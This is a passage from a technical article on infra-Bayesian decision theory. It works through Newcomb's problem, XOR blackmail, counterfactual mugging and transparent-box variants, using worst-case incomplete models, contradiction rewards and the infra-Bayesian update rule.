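| Two boxes, ordinary payoffs | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
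| One box, with contradictions | $1,000,000 | Best possible | $1,000,000 |
| Two boxes, with contradictions | Best possible | $1,000 | $1,000 |

With the ordinary payoffs, a one-boxer might get an empty box, so two-boxing has the better worst case. The contradiction outcome changes this by ensuring that an incorrect prediction is never worse for the agent than a correct one. The worst-case value of each policy is then what it earns when correctly predicted, which is $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, so the agent takes one box.

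The argument works for any problem in which a wrong forecast always shows up as a contradiction. This holds in Newcomb's problem because there is only one decision and every agent faces it. The argument can fail if the forecast concerns a situation the agent never reaches, as happens in one version of the transparent-box puzzle.

One reader of Kosoy's proposal objected that the problem already specifies that a one-boxer gets nothing if the predictor expected two-boxing, so replacing this with a reward means solving a different problem. Kosoy replied that an agent with this model collects the highest reward available in a repeated Newcomb's problem, so an onlooker would have to agree that it behaves rationally, however it models the world. The reader then suggested a model that is easier to accept, in which the payoffs stay the same but a bystander offers a billion dollars to anyone who proves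 the predictor wrong. An agent that chooses by its worst case will also one-box under this model.

If the real predictor makes a mistake, the one-boxer finds an empty box and gets no reward. Its model ruled this out, so the one-boxer learns that the model was false.

### Noisy predictors and hidden coins

Kosoy models a fallible predictor as a perfect one whose forecasts pass through noise. Suppose the noise reverses 1% of the forecasts. The predictor fills the box according to the noisy forecast, but a contradiction occurs only if the agent departs from the original forecast. When the original forecast is correct, a one-boxer earns $990,000 on average and a two-boxer earns $11,000, the same figures an evidential reasoner calculates from the predictor's record. The model also allows a two-boxer to occasionally receive $1,001,000, which happens when the noise reverses the forecast.

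An agent that can toss a coin out of the predictor's sight is harder to represent. If it one-boxes on heads and two-boxes on tails, it has an even chance of contradicting the predictor, whatever the predictor expected. If a contradiction were worth $10,000,000, the agent would conclude that tossing a coin guarantees it more than $5,000,000 a round on average, which is nonsense. The theory therefore considers only deterministic policies. An agent may still use a coin, but the toss counts as an observation from the environment. The policy specifies what to do after heads and after tails, and the predictor may foresee the result.

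That leaves out the predictor studied by Bell and colleagues, which knows the agent's probabilities but not its acts. No single act can contradict a probability. Kosoy sketched a solution in which the model contains a statistical test. Suppose the predictor assigns probability p to one-boxing in each round, and fills the box with probability p. An imaginary gambler bets against the predictor in every round, losing $1 if the agent two-boxes and winning 1/p − 1 dollars if the agent one-boxes. If p is correct, the gambler breaks even on average. For each number n, the agent has an incomplete model consisting of all environments in which the gambler's winnings never exceed n dollars.

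If the agent always one-boxes, the gambler wins 1/p − 1 dollars in every round. This is at least 1 − p, the probability that the box is empty. So if the winnings can't exceed $10, the agent can expect at most ten empty boxes in its lifetime, which is a negligible loss for a patient agent. If the agent instead two-boxes at random in one round out of ten, the gambler's losses offset its winnings on average at p = 0.9, so the box may be empty a tenth of the time. The model thus reproduces how the box's contents depend on the agent's policy, which a learner that compares single actions can't detect. However, the model is much more complicated than the four steps above, and the agent has to learn which n is large enough.

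### Newcomb's problem in Gelb's formalisation

Brittany Gelb gives the full encoding and a general recipe for any problem of this kind. Her models modify partially observable Markov decision processes, in which the agent sees only part of the current state, by allowing the next state to be uncertain in the way an incomplete model is uncertain. The state always records the policy the predictor expects, which the agent can't see, and the observations so far in the current round.

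At the start of a round, the forecast may be any policy. If an action agrees with the forecast policy, the next observation follows the rules of the puzzle. If it disagrees, there is no next state, and the process stops. When the round is over, a new one begins, and the forecast may again be any policy.

In Newcomb's problem the agent makes one choice, then observes how much money it received. Gelb measures outcomes by losses between 0 and 1, with $1,000,000 as a loss of 0 and $1,000 as a loss of 1.

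| Forecast policy | Agent's action | Next observation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One box | $1,000,000 | 0 |
| One-box | Two boxes | None (forbidden) | 0 |
| Two-box | Two boxes | $1,000 | 1 |
| Two-box | One box | None (forbidden) | 0 |

With losses in place of rewards, the worst case is the highest expected loss over the possible forecasts. One-boxing has an expected loss of 0 under both forecasts, while two-boxing has a loss of 0 under one and 1 under the other, so its worst case is 1. One-boxing is therefore optimal, with a worst-case loss of 0. The $1,001,000 payoff does not need an assigned loss, because only a forbidden transition could lead to it.

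The same calculation holds for any number of rounds, so a learner that has this model among its hypotheses and achieves low regret must end up one-boxing in the repeated game. The simple learner in the previous section also ended up one-boxing when the predictor foresaw its acts, so the encoding adds little on this puzzle. It is more useful where the predictor responds to what the agent would have done.

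### Probabilities that sum to less than 1

The forbidden transitions have an expected loss of 0 because Gelb represents them with contributions that assign no probability to any outcome. Contributions are like probability distributions, except that the probabilities may sum to less than 1. An expected loss is the sum of each outcome's loss multiplied by its probability, so any missing probability has the same effect as an outcome with a loss of 0, the lowest possible loss.

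Contributions are most useful when a contradiction is possible but not certain. Suppose a host gives each visitor $10 on arrival if he predicts that the visitor would return a lost wallet. A wallet with $1 in it turns up on one visit in a hundred. A visitor can get at most $11, so let the loss be the number of dollars by which she falls short of $11. Suppose the host predicts that a visitor would keep the wallet, but she would in fact return it. With probability 0.99 there is no wallet and she gets nothing, a loss of 11. With probability 0.01 she finds a wallet and returns it, which contradicts the prediction, so this probability is left out of the expected loss. Her expected loss is therefore 0.99 × 11 = 10.89.

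An incomplete model built from contributions is a closed, convex set of them. If the set contains a contribution, it also contains every contribution obtained by lowering some of its probabilities. These extra members don't change the worst case, because removing probability can't increase the expected loss. A distribution can also belong to the set partially. If the set contains a distribution scaled to 70% but not to any higher percentage, the distribution belongs to it to degree 0.7. Kosoy had already suggested sets with degrees of membership in 2018, but with a different formula, which gave the agent a bonus that grew as the degree of membership fell.

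### Infinite reward or the best ordinary reward

When Appel and Kosoy presented the theory in 2020, they valued a contradiction either as infinite reward or as the highest ordinary reward at every step from then on. Appel used infinite reward in the post on decision theory because it could encode more problems, though he thought the second, bounded version was mathematically cleaner and fitted better with learning theory. Gelb's contributions implement the bounded version.

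Under both versions, the agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, where a contradiction only has to be worth more than $1,000 for it to do so. The versions give different results for the host if the visitor can also stay at home and earn $1. With infinite reward, a host who misjudges an honest visitor gives her a 1% chance of an infinite payoff, so her expected payoff is infinite. The worst case is therefore a host who judges her correctly, which guarantees her $10 for visiting, so she goes. With bounded reward, being misjudged is worth only 0.01 × $11 = 11 cents on average. This becomes the worst case, and she stays at home because 11 cents is less than $1.

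Appel's general condition is that the agent must gain more from the contradictions a misprediction leads to than it loses from being mispredicted. Infinite reward always meets this condition if there is any chance of a contradiction. The bounded version may not, if the situation that would expose the error is very unlikely or far in the future. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a contradiction 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its value.

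Repetition raises the visitor's guarantee in the bounded version because, in Gelb's encoding, a contradiction in any round removes the probability of the entire history, along with all its losses. Over ten visits, a host who always misjudges the honest visitor has a 9.6% chance of being contradicted at least once, and the visitor's guarantee rises to about $1.05 a visit, slightly more than she earns at home. From 990 visits on, the worst case is a host who judges her correctly every time.

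### Adding a constant to every loss

The bounded version has a peculiarity that Kosoy concedes. In causal, evidential and functional decision theory, adding the same constant to every loss changes no decision. In disambiguative decision theory (DDT), her 2025 name for the decision rule that infra-Bayesianism implies, it can. Going back to a single visit, suppose the visitor has to pay a tax of $100 whatever she does:

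| | Loss before the tax | Loss after the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 10 | 110 |
| Visit, correctly judged | 1 | 101 |
| Visit, misjudged | 0.99 × 11 = 10.89 | 0.99 × 111 = 109.89 |

Before the tax, the worst case of a visit is a loss of 10.89, and she stays at home. After the tax, it is a loss of 109.89, and she goes. The tax applies to every real outcome but not to the contradiction, whose loss is still 0. A 1% chance of contradiction therefore reduces the loss from a visit by more than before, although the tax doesn't change how the real outcomes compare.

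The worst-case rule alone doesn't cause this. In Kosoy and Pathak's slot-machine problems, all probabilities sum to 1, and the paper drops a constant from the reward because it shifts everything equally and so affects neither the regret nor any choice.

In reply, Kosoy says she thinks the dependence on constants may be an inevitable consequence of learning, which needs bounds on the loss, but she isn't ready to make that case. She has also considered letting the constant grow without limit. Any chance of a contradiction then outweighs every ordinary consideration, much as an infinite reward would, and further constants make no difference. But she believes this idealised rule is incompatible with learning, because its verdicts can jump when a probability changes only slightly.

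The host example contains such a jump. If a wallet turns up once in a billion visits, the idealised rule guarantees an honest visitor $10. If wallets never turn up, the guarantee is zero, because nothing could expose a host who misjudges her. No realistic amount of experience can distinguish these two cases, yet the visitor should go in the first and stay at home in the second. This is a good reason to prefer the bounded version for a learning agent. It doesn't settle which constant is right, and a designer who has to choose a scale for the losses may also be choosing some of the agent's decisions.

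### Counterfactuals that come with the model

An agent that decides by asking "what would happen if I took both boxes?" needs an answer even for acts it won't perform. Kosoy says that other AI alignment researchers have tried to supply these answers by starting from an objective description of the universe, such as a program that generates it. The agent has to find every copy of itself in this description, and anything else whose behaviour is logically tied to its own, and then imagine that it controls them all at once. She says that nobody has found a rigorous definition of this procedure that handles all the standard puzzles. Functional decision theory assumes that there are answers for the acts an agent won't perform.

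An agent with an incomplete model learns a description of the universe from its own point of view and never has an objective one. Its description already includes what follows each of its actions under each possible forecast. In Newcomb's problem, this is the four-row table above. The agent compares the worst case for one-boxing with the worst case for two-boxing. It doesn't have to work out that the predictor ran a copy of its program, or where that copy is.

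Kosoy concludes from this that counterfactuals have no meaning independent of an observer. From the agent's point of view, outwitting the predictor would lead to the best possible outcome. From the predictor's point of view, an agent that one-boxed against its forecast would find an empty box. From outside, "the perfect predictor is wrong" is an event of probability zero, and the question of what would follow has no answer. She requires only that these points of view be consistent with one another.

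This moves some of the difficulty instead of removing it, because a learner still needs a suitable model among its hypotheses and must learn from experience whether to rely on it.

In Newcomb's problem, experience can show the agent which hypothesis is wrong. Suppose that, besides the model with a perfect predictor, the agent has the hypothesis that box B is always full. Under this hypothesis two-boxing guarantees $1,001,000, whereas the highest payoff guaranteed under the predictor model is $1,000,000. A learner that starts with the hypothesis with the highest guaranteed payoff will therefore take both boxes. If a predictor foresees this choice, the learner gets $1,000, rejects the hypothesis and switches to one-boxing. If the box is always full, the learner gets $1,001,000, which is impossible under the predictor model.

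## XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging

In Newcomb's problem, the agent chooses before it sees anything that depends on the forecast. In XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging, the agent receives an observation before it chooses, and the action that has earned more reward after that observation is part of the worse policy. So an agent that learns only from what follows its actions can keep making the same mistake no matter how much experience it has.

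### XOR blackmail

A house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation, which would cause $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer knows whether the house has termites, and can predict whether the owner would pay if he sent her a letter demanding $1,000. He sends the letter if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the owner will pay. The letter explains this rule. (XOR is the logical operator for "one or the other, but not both".)

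| | Sound house (99%) | Infested house (1%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner who would pay | Letter; pays $1,000 | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Owner who would refuse | No letter; loses nothing | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

Termites cost each owner an average of $10,000 a round. The owner who would pay the blackmailer also hands over $1,000 in 99 rounds out of 100, which adds an average of $990 a round.

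EDT recommends paying. Once the letter has arrived, paying is evidence that the house is sound and refusing is evidence of termites, so an EDT agent expects to lose $1,000 if it pays and $1,000,000 if it refuses. CDT recommends refusing because the payment has no effect on termites. FDT also recommends refusing, because a policy of refusing costs $990 less on average.

### An ordinary learner pays the blackmailer

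Kosoy says that a classical learner fails when this puzzle repeats. The calculation below illustrates how that can happen, but it is not a published result. It uses the simple learner from the repeated Newcomb's problem, which moves its estimate for an action halfway towards each new reward. The blackmailer foresees every act, including the learner's random experiments.

Suppose both estimates start at $0 and the learner begins by refusing. For about a hundred rounds, it probably gets no letter. Then the house has termites, the letter arrives, and the learner refuses and loses $1,000,000. Its estimate for refusing falls to −$500,000, so it now prefers to pay. The blackmailer foresees this and starts sending letters when the house is sound. Each payment costs $1,000, and the estimate for paying approaches −$1,000. Whenever the learner refuses a letter as an experiment, the house turns out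 to have termites. The estimate for refusing approaches −$1,000,000, and the learner keeps paying.

These estimates are accurate. After a letter, owners who pay lose $1,000 and owners who refuse lose $1,000,000. But the learner starts recording only when it opens the letter, so it misses the earlier disadvantage of paying, which is that an owner who would pay gets a letter in 99% of rounds and an owner who would refuse gets one in only 1%. Even a learner that would refuse in nine rounds out of ten pays in response to eleven of every twelve letters it receives, because the blackmailer writes mostly in the rounds when the learner would pay.

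The result changes if the blackmailer knows only the probability that the owner will pay and draws his forecast at random with that probability. His letters are then occasionally false. Once a letter has arrived, the chance of termites is the same whether the owner pays or refuses, so paying is $1,000 worse on average and the learner ends up refusing.

This is the reverse of the result in Newcomb's problem. There, the learner found the better policy when the predictor foresaw its actions, but could not settle on it when the predictor knew only the probabilities of those actions and the learner kept experimenting. So the learner has trouble with one of the two problems whichever kind of predictor it faces.

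A learner that compared whole policies would eventually discover that refusing is cheaper, but it would need a lot of data because a rare loss of $1,000,000 makes the totals vary widely. After 80,000 rounds of each policy, the $990 difference would be only about twice its standard error.

### The incomplete-model agent refuses

Gelb encodes the puzzle the same way as Newcomb's problem, so a contradiction again removes probability. A loss of $1,000,000 counts as 1, a loss of $1,000 as 0.001, and no loss as 0.

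| Agent's policy | Blackmailer expects payment | Blackmailer expects refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099 | 0.99 × 0 = 0 | 0.01099 |
| Refuse | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.01 |

Two of these cells contain contradictions. If the agent would pay but the blackmailer expects refusal, then in 99% of cases no letter arrives and the agent loses nothing. In the other 1%, the house has termites, the letter arrives, and the agent pays. This contradicts the forecast, so that 0.01 of probability disappears, along with the million-dollar loss. If the agent would refuse but the blackmailer expects payment, the letter arrives in 99% of cases and the agent refuses, which contradicts the forecast and removes that 0.99. Only the 1% chance of termites without a letter remains.

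The worst-case loss is $10,000 for refusing and $10,990 for paying, and each equals the true average loss. Gelb shows that the same holds for any number of rounds, so a learner that has this model and achieves low regret must come to refuse.

### Counterfactual mugging

A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he gives the agent $10,000, but only if he predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent knows these rules, and the coin has landed heads.

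A policy of paying earns an average of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 a round, while a policy of refusing earns nothing. Yet CDT and EDT both recommend refusing, because the agent already knows that the coin landed heads, so paying loses $100 and neither causes nor is evidence of any benefit. FDT recommends paying because it compares the policies.

An ordinary learner refuses too. After heads, it records −$100 when it pays and $0 when it refuses, whatever the predictor expected. So, unlike in XOR blackmail, it doesn't matter whether the predictor foresees the learner's acts or knows only their probabilities. The $10,000 arrives in other rounds, after tails, when the learner has no choice to make, so it never raises the learner's estimate for paying. As the learner pays less often, its income after tails falls towards zero. If it would pay only one time in ten, its average falls to $495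 a round, but its estimates for the two actions after heads don't change.

Suppose that on tails the predictor instead gave $10,000 to agents that paid the last time the coin landed heads. The coin lands tails an average of once between consecutive heads, so paying $100 would earn an average of $10,000 in later rounds. A patient learner that remembered its last response to heads could learn to pay. The original puzzle is harder because the reward depends on what the agent would have done in the same round if the coin had landed the other way.

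In Gelb's model, receiving $10,000 has a loss of 0, paying $100 has a loss of 1, and receiving nothing has a loss of 1 − 100/10,100, or about 0.990.

| Agent's policy | Predictor expects payment | Predictor expects refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Refuse | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 × 0.990 + 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.990 | 0.990 |

The agent pays in counterfactual mugging. If the predictor wrongly expects refusal, the agent gets nothing on tails, but paying on heads contradicts the prediction, which removes half of the probability. The misprediction is therefore slightly better for the agent than a correct prediction.

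The result doesn't require a fair coin. Suppose the coin lands heads only one time in ten. If the predictor expects refusal, an agent that would pay has only a 10% chance of exposing the error. Its worst case is therefore that the predictor misjudges it, with a loss of 0.9 × 0.990 = 0.891, which is less than the 0.990 for refusing. The agent pays whenever paying is the better policy, provided heads has some chance of coming up. If that chance were zero, the two policies would have the same worst case, and a later puzzle depends on this kind of tie.

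Adding a constant to every loss does not change the choice in either puzzle, although it did change the choice of the visitor who might find a wallet.

### Whether the agent can learn the right model

Kosoy told AXRP in 2021 that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes", and gave counterfactual mugging as one of her examples. Appel was more guarded in 2020, writing that this kind of analysis is in a sense cheating because it assumes that the agent already has the right model. He wrote that it would be more interesting to know whether an agent with a broad range of hypotheses can learn to handle the puzzle by facing it repeatedly.

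For example, suppose the agent considers both the predictor model and the hypothesis that the mugger never gives anybody anything. If the agent refuses to pay after heads, it gets nothing after tails under either hypothesis, so it could go on refusing forever without learning which is true. To find out, it has to be willing to pay when the coin lands heads.

A learner that starts with the hypothesis with the highest guarantee will do this, since the predictor model guarantees $4,950 a round and the other hypothesis guarantees nothing. If the mugger never pays, the learner finds out at the first tails. On average, heads comes up once before then, so the expected cost of the test is $100.

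### The infra-Bayesian update rule

The tables above compare policies before the coin lands. An agent that meets the mugger after heads must update its model on what it has seen, and the obvious way to do this gives the wrong answer.

A Bayesian who sees heads discards every history that begins with tails and rescales the rest so that their probabilities sum to 1. The infra-Bayesian update also discards those histories, but it keeps their value. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* gives the rule in a compact form. Each member of the model is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a weight, and b is a constant. If f assigns a value to each history, the pair as a whole is worth λ times the expected value of f under μ, plus b. After an observation, the pair changes as follows:

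(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

Here L is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for all others, and g gives the value of the histories that are ruled out. The first part of the new pair keeps the remaining histories at their original probabilities. The second part adds the expected value of the ruled-out histories to the constant. A final step rescales the whole model, but it shifts and stretches every option's value in the same way, so the best option stays the same.

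In counterfactual mugging, λ starts at 1 and the constant b at 0. After heads, both environments keep half of their probability. If the predictor expected payment, the tails branch had a loss of 0, so b is 0. If he expected refusal, the tails branch had a loss of 0.990, so b is 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.495.

| Choice after heads | Predictor expected payment | Predictor expected refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
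| Pay, with the constant | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0 + 0.495 = 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Refuse, with the constant | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.495 + 0.495 = 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Pay, without the constant | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Refuse, without the constant | 0 | 0.495 | 0.495 |

The agent pays if the constant is included, because the worst cases are then the same as before the toss. Without the constant, refusing has a slightly lower worst-case loss, so the agent keeps its $100.

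The agent can't change what would have happened on tails, but the constant still matters in an incomplete model because it differs between environments. It makes the environment in which the predictor expected refusal look worse, and that environment determines the worst case for refusing. If the agent believed in a single environment, the constant would make no difference. For example, an agent that was sure the mugger always gives $10,000 on tails would add $5,000 to the values of both paying and refusing, and it would refuse.

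The same rule works after the blackmailer's letter arrives. If he expected payment, he sent the letter with probability 0.99, and the branch without a letter adds a constant of 0.01 for the termites. If he expected refusal, he sent it with probability 0.01, and the constant is 0 because a house without a letter is sound. The worst-case losses are again 0.01099 for paying and 0.01 for refusing. If the agent leaves out the constants, the loss for paying drops to 0.00099 and it pays, as EDT recommends.

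When the model contains a single probability distribution, the update reduces to Bayes' rule. An agent with several models must also reweight them. A Bayesian multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observation. The infra-Bayesian agent multiplies each model's weight by how much is still at stake under that model. This is the gap between the value the model guarantees if everything still possible turns out as well as it could and the value it guarantees if everything turns out as badly as it could. For an ordinary probability distribution, the gap equals the probability of the observation. A model under which nothing can affect the guaranteed value any more has a gap of zero and drops out, so one hopeless hypothesis doesn't make the agent give up.

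The rule is demanding because the value of a discarded branch can depend on what the agent would have done there, so the agent needs to know its own policy for situations it is no longer in. The mugging has no other decisions, but a realistic problem would have many. Appel described this requirement as part of a theoretical gold standard that real agents don't meet.

### Dynamic consistency

An agent is dynamically consistent if, after any observation, it does what it would have planned to do in that situation. Appel and Kosoy proved that the infra-Bayesian update has this property. If two policies differ only in what the agent does after a certain observation, the agent ranks them the same way before and after updating on that observation.

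An agent that reasons about the worst case needs such a rule even when nothing predicts what it will do. Suppose a coin toss sends a street vendor either to the beach or to the park, and she has no idea how likely a hot day is. At the beach, she earns $100 on a hot day and nothing on a cold one. At the park, she can sell soup, which earns $60 on a cold day and nothing on a hot one, or sandwiches, which earn $20 in any weather.

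| Plan for the park | Average on a hot day | Average on a cold day | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | $50 + $0 = $50 | $0 + $30 = $30 | $30 |
| Sandwiches | $50 + $10 = $60 | $0 + $10 = $10 | $10 |

Before the toss, she plans to sell soup because it protects her against a cold day, and the chance of going to the beach already protects her against a hot one. The toss then results in her going to the park. If she now ignores the beach, soup guarantees nothing and sandwiches guarantee $20, so she switches to sandwiches. If she keeps the value of the beach as a constant ($50 for a hot day and $0 for a cold one), she still prefers soup.

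Bayesians don't have this problem in an ordinary environment. The vendor could avoid it by assigning a probability to a hot day, since the beach would then add the same amount to both plans. But in counterfactual mugging, a Bayesian's preference changes after the toss. Before the toss, a Bayesian that understood the rules would want to be an agent that pays, and would commit to paying if it could. After heads, it refuses to pay because it cares only about the branch it is in.

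### Updateless decision theory

Updateless decision theory (UDT) avoids the conflict by never updating. The agent finds the policy with the highest expected value, judged by its beliefs before any observation, and then does what that policy prescribes for its current situation. In counterfactual mugging, the best policy is to pay on heads, so a UDT agent pays.

The infra-Bayesian agent does update, but the constant leads it to the same action. Appel and Kosoy proved a general version of this in 2020. Suppose the agent is uncertain among a set of environments, each of which may respond to its whole policy. The theory can represent this uncertainty so that the agent chooses the policy with the best worst case over the set. If the set contains only one environment, the agent chooses what UDT would. The proof assumes that what the agent would do in the distant future has little influence on what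 happens now. It also uses the most general form of the theory, which can faithfully represent some problems that the encoding with contradictions can't.

Like FDT, UDT assumes an account of what would happen under policies the agent won't follow. The infra-Bayesian agent gets this account from its model.

### Does paying after heads waste $100?

The natural objection to paying is that the coin has already landed heads, so the agent can no longer get the $10,000. The agent knows this and still gives up $100. The constant in the update rule can look like a way to make the agent care about money it can no longer get. The vendor has the same complaint, since a good day at the beach is no use to her once she is at the park.

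One reader of Appel and Kosoy's posts pressed this point about a different example. He asked why his past self, who cared about both outcomes of the toss, should be right and his present self, who knows how the coin landed, should be wrong. Kosoy replied that one could also ask why a Bayesian's later beliefs should follow by Bayes' rule from starting probabilities that are subjective. She thought it was still worth asking what an agent would do if its earlier self could enforce its wishes, and said that such an agent would need a dynamically consistent update. She added that guarantees of low regret are defined from the agent's starting point, so an algorithm built to meet them should stay consistent with it.

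The second reason is the stronger one for a theory of learning. In a thousand rounds, an agent that refuses saves about $50,000 on heads and misses about $5,000,000 on tails. If the predictor judges every round separately, the objector may correctly answer that refusing once would save $100 and lose nothing in any other round. But an agent that accepts this argument after one heads will accept it after every heads, so it will always refuse. Its regret is $4,950 a round, and more experience doesn't reduce it.

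The reply is less convincing if the agent meets the mugger only once and never had a chance to plan. Half of the agents with a policy of paying lose $100, and an agent that has seen heads knows it is one of them. Low regret over many rounds gives it no reason to pay. It has a reason only if it cares about how its policy does across both outcomes of the toss. A dynamically consistent agent cares about this, but that doesn't prove that every agent should.

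Kosoy also accepts that an agent shouldn't always defer to its earlier self, because it may later be in a better position to reason. For example, it may have run a computation whose result it couldn't foresee. Its beliefs about the outside world may then change in ways the usual rule doesn't allow, but the rule applies again if the agent treats the result as another observation.

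## Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

In counterfactual mugging, if a predictor wrongly predicts that an agent won't pay, the coin may land heads and the agent may prove him wrong by paying. This risk to the predictor can disappear in Newcomb's problem if both boxes are transparent. An agent with an incomplete model may then settle for $1,000 a round when it could have had $1,000,000.

The amounts are the same as in the original puzzle, but now the agent sees whether box B holds the million before it chooses. A policy must specify a choice for each case, so there are four policies: always one-box, one-box only if box B is empty, one-box only if box B is full, and always two-box.

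An agent that sees a full box can get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, and CDT recommends doing so. EDT recommends the same, unless the agent was certain it would never see a full box. In that case EDT gives no answer, because it can't condition on an event of probability zero. FDT recommends taking only the full box. As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, a critic of FDT, summarises it, the argument for this is that one-boxers fare better in this problem, so we should regard one-boxing as rational.

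### Three versions of the forecast

*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* distinguishes three versions of the puzzle. In the empty-box version, the predictor leaves box B empty if and only if it expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing it empty. In the full-box version, the predictor fills box B if and only if it expects the agent to take only box B on seeing it full. The noisy version is like the full-box version, except that the predictor also fills the box with a small probability ε for agents that would take both.

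The table gives the true payoff of each policy in the first two versions and its worst-case loss under Gelb's model. In the empty-box version, $1,001,000 counts as a loss of 0 and $1,000 as a loss of 1. In the full-box version, $1,000,000 counts as a loss of 0, $1,000 as 0.999 and $0 as 1.

| Policy | Empty-box version: payoff | Worst-case loss | Full-box version: payoff | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
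| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | 0.001 | $1,000,000 | 1 |
| One-box only if box B is empty | $1,001,000 | 0 | $0 | 1 |
| One-box only if box B is full | $1,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 | 0.999 |
| Always two-box | $1,000 | 1 | $1,000 | 0.999 |

In the empty-box version, the worst-case losses rank the policies correctly. The best policy is to take only box B if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. An agent with this policy never sees box B empty. If the predictor wrongly expected the agent to take both boxes on seeing box B empty, it would leave box B empty, and the agent would then take only box B, contradicting the forecast.

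In the full-box version, the losses are wrong for both of the best policies. Suppose the agent would one-box only if box B is full, but the predictor expects it to always two-box. The predictor leaves box B empty, and the agent sees the empty box and takes both, as predicted. The forecast was wrong only about what the agent would do with a full box, which the agent never sees. Nothing therefore contradicts the forecast, and the agent's loss is 0.999 instead of 0.

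An agent that always one-boxes has a similar problem. If the predictor expects it to one-box only if box B is empty, the agent finds box B empty, takes it and gets nothing. Its worst-case loss is therefore 1, so in the model it ranks below an agent that always two-boxes, although the one-boxer would actually earn a thousand times as much.

Appel explains the difference between the two versions in terms of what the agent gives up. A perfect predictor causes no trouble if the agent makes a bad situation worse in order to prevent it, as when it leaves $1,000 behind on seeing an empty box. A false forecast then puts the agent in that situation, where it can refute the forecast. Trouble arises when the agent must make a good situation worse in order to bring it about, because a false forecast then keeps the agent out of that situation, so the agent cannot refute it.

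### What the tie does to a learner

Under the full-box model, the policy that earns $1,000,000 and the policy that always two-boxes have the same worst-case loss. Gelb concludes that an agent following either policy can have low regret under this model, and that the agent will learn to expect an empty box.

The two actions remain tied even after the agent sees a full box. Under the update rule from the previous section, the agent keeps the value of the branch in which the box was empty. In the worst case for both actions, the predictor expected the agent always to two-box, and that branch contributes a loss of 0.999 whichever action the agent now takes.

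Other hypotheses can then determine the agent's choice. Suppose the agent gives a little weight to the hypothesis that somebody fills box B at random once in a thousand rounds, regardless of the agent's policy. Under this hypothesis, taking both boxes when box B is full pays $1,000 more. Both choices are equally good under the predictor model, so the agent adopts a policy of always two-boxing, and the predictor leaves the box empty. A long run of empty boxes lowers the weight of the random hypothesis, but never to zero, and any positive weight is enough to break a tie. The agent therefore earns $1,000 a round forever. With luck, another hypothesis might have led it to one-box instead.

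Kosoy notes that in some variants the agent strictly prefers a worse policy. For example, suppose the agent may take $5,000 instead of playing. Playing guarantees only $1,000 under the model, so the agent takes the $5,000 every round, and a tie-breaking rule would not change its choice.

An agent that could commit in advance to one-boxing would avoid the problem, a remedy discussed in a later section. The remedy used here is to make the predictor slightly unreliable.

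### How noise repairs the model

In the noisy version, an agent that always two-boxes earns an average of $1,000 + ε × $1,000,000. This is less than $1,000,000 if ε is below 0.999, which is the range Gelb considers. With ε = 0.01, the two-boxer averages $11,000 a round, while an agent that one-boxes when it sees a full box still earns $1,000,000.

A two-boxer can now receive $1,001,000, so that amount has a loss of 0. The loss is about 0.001 for $1,000,000, about 0.999 for $1,000, and 1 for nothing.

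Suppose again that the agent would one-box only if box B is full, and that the predictor wrongly expects it always to two-box. With probability 0.99, box B is empty and the agent takes both boxes, for a loss of 0.999. With probability 0.01, box B is full and the agent takes only that box. This contradicts the prediction, so the 0.01 of probability is removed and adds nothing to the expected loss, which is 0.99 × 0.999 = 0.989.

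The worst case for an agent that always two-boxes is a correct forecast. The agent then has the same 99% chance of losing 0.999, and otherwise it receives $1,001,000, a loss of 0. Its expected loss is also 0.989, so noise doesn't break the tie in a single round.

If the game is repeated for n rounds, a predictor that makes the same mistake in every round avoids contradiction with probability (1 − ε)^n. A contradiction in any round removes the whole history, so the average loss per round is 0.999 × (1 − ε)^n, which goes to zero as n grows. An agent that always two-boxes never contradicts a forecast that it will two-box, so its worst-case loss stays at 0.989.

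The predictor may do more damage by making fewer mistakes. If it misjudges the agent in m rounds out of n, the history survives with probability 0.99^m, and the average loss per round is

0.99^m × [0.999 × m + 0.001 × (n − m)] / n.

Each additional mistake costs the agent another million if the history survives, but makes survival less likely. The worst case is the value of m that maximises the product:

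| Rounds | Average loss if every forecast is wrong | Wrong forecasts in the worst case | Worst-case average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.989 | 1 | 0.989 |
| 2 | 0.979 | 2 | 0.979 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 99 | 0.366 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 98 | 0.037 |
| 10,000 | Practically 0 | 89 | 0.004 |
| 100,000 | Practically 0 | 0 | 0.001 |

By the second round, one-boxing on a full box has a lower worst-case loss than always two-boxing. After 1,000 rounds, one-boxing guarantees an average of about $964,000 a round. From 98,901 rounds on, the worst case is a predictor that never misjudges the agent, and the guarantee equals the true payoff of $1,000,000.

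Wrong forecasts add at most about 37 rounds' worth of the prize to the worst-case total, however long the game lasts. This bound is roughly 1/(eε) rounds' worth, where e is about 2.718 and ε is the probability that the predictor fills the box by mistake, so it grows as the noise shrinks. If the predictor makes this mistake once in a million times, the bound is about 368,000 rounds' worth, and the agent needs about 37 million rounds to bring the average per round down to 1% of the prize.

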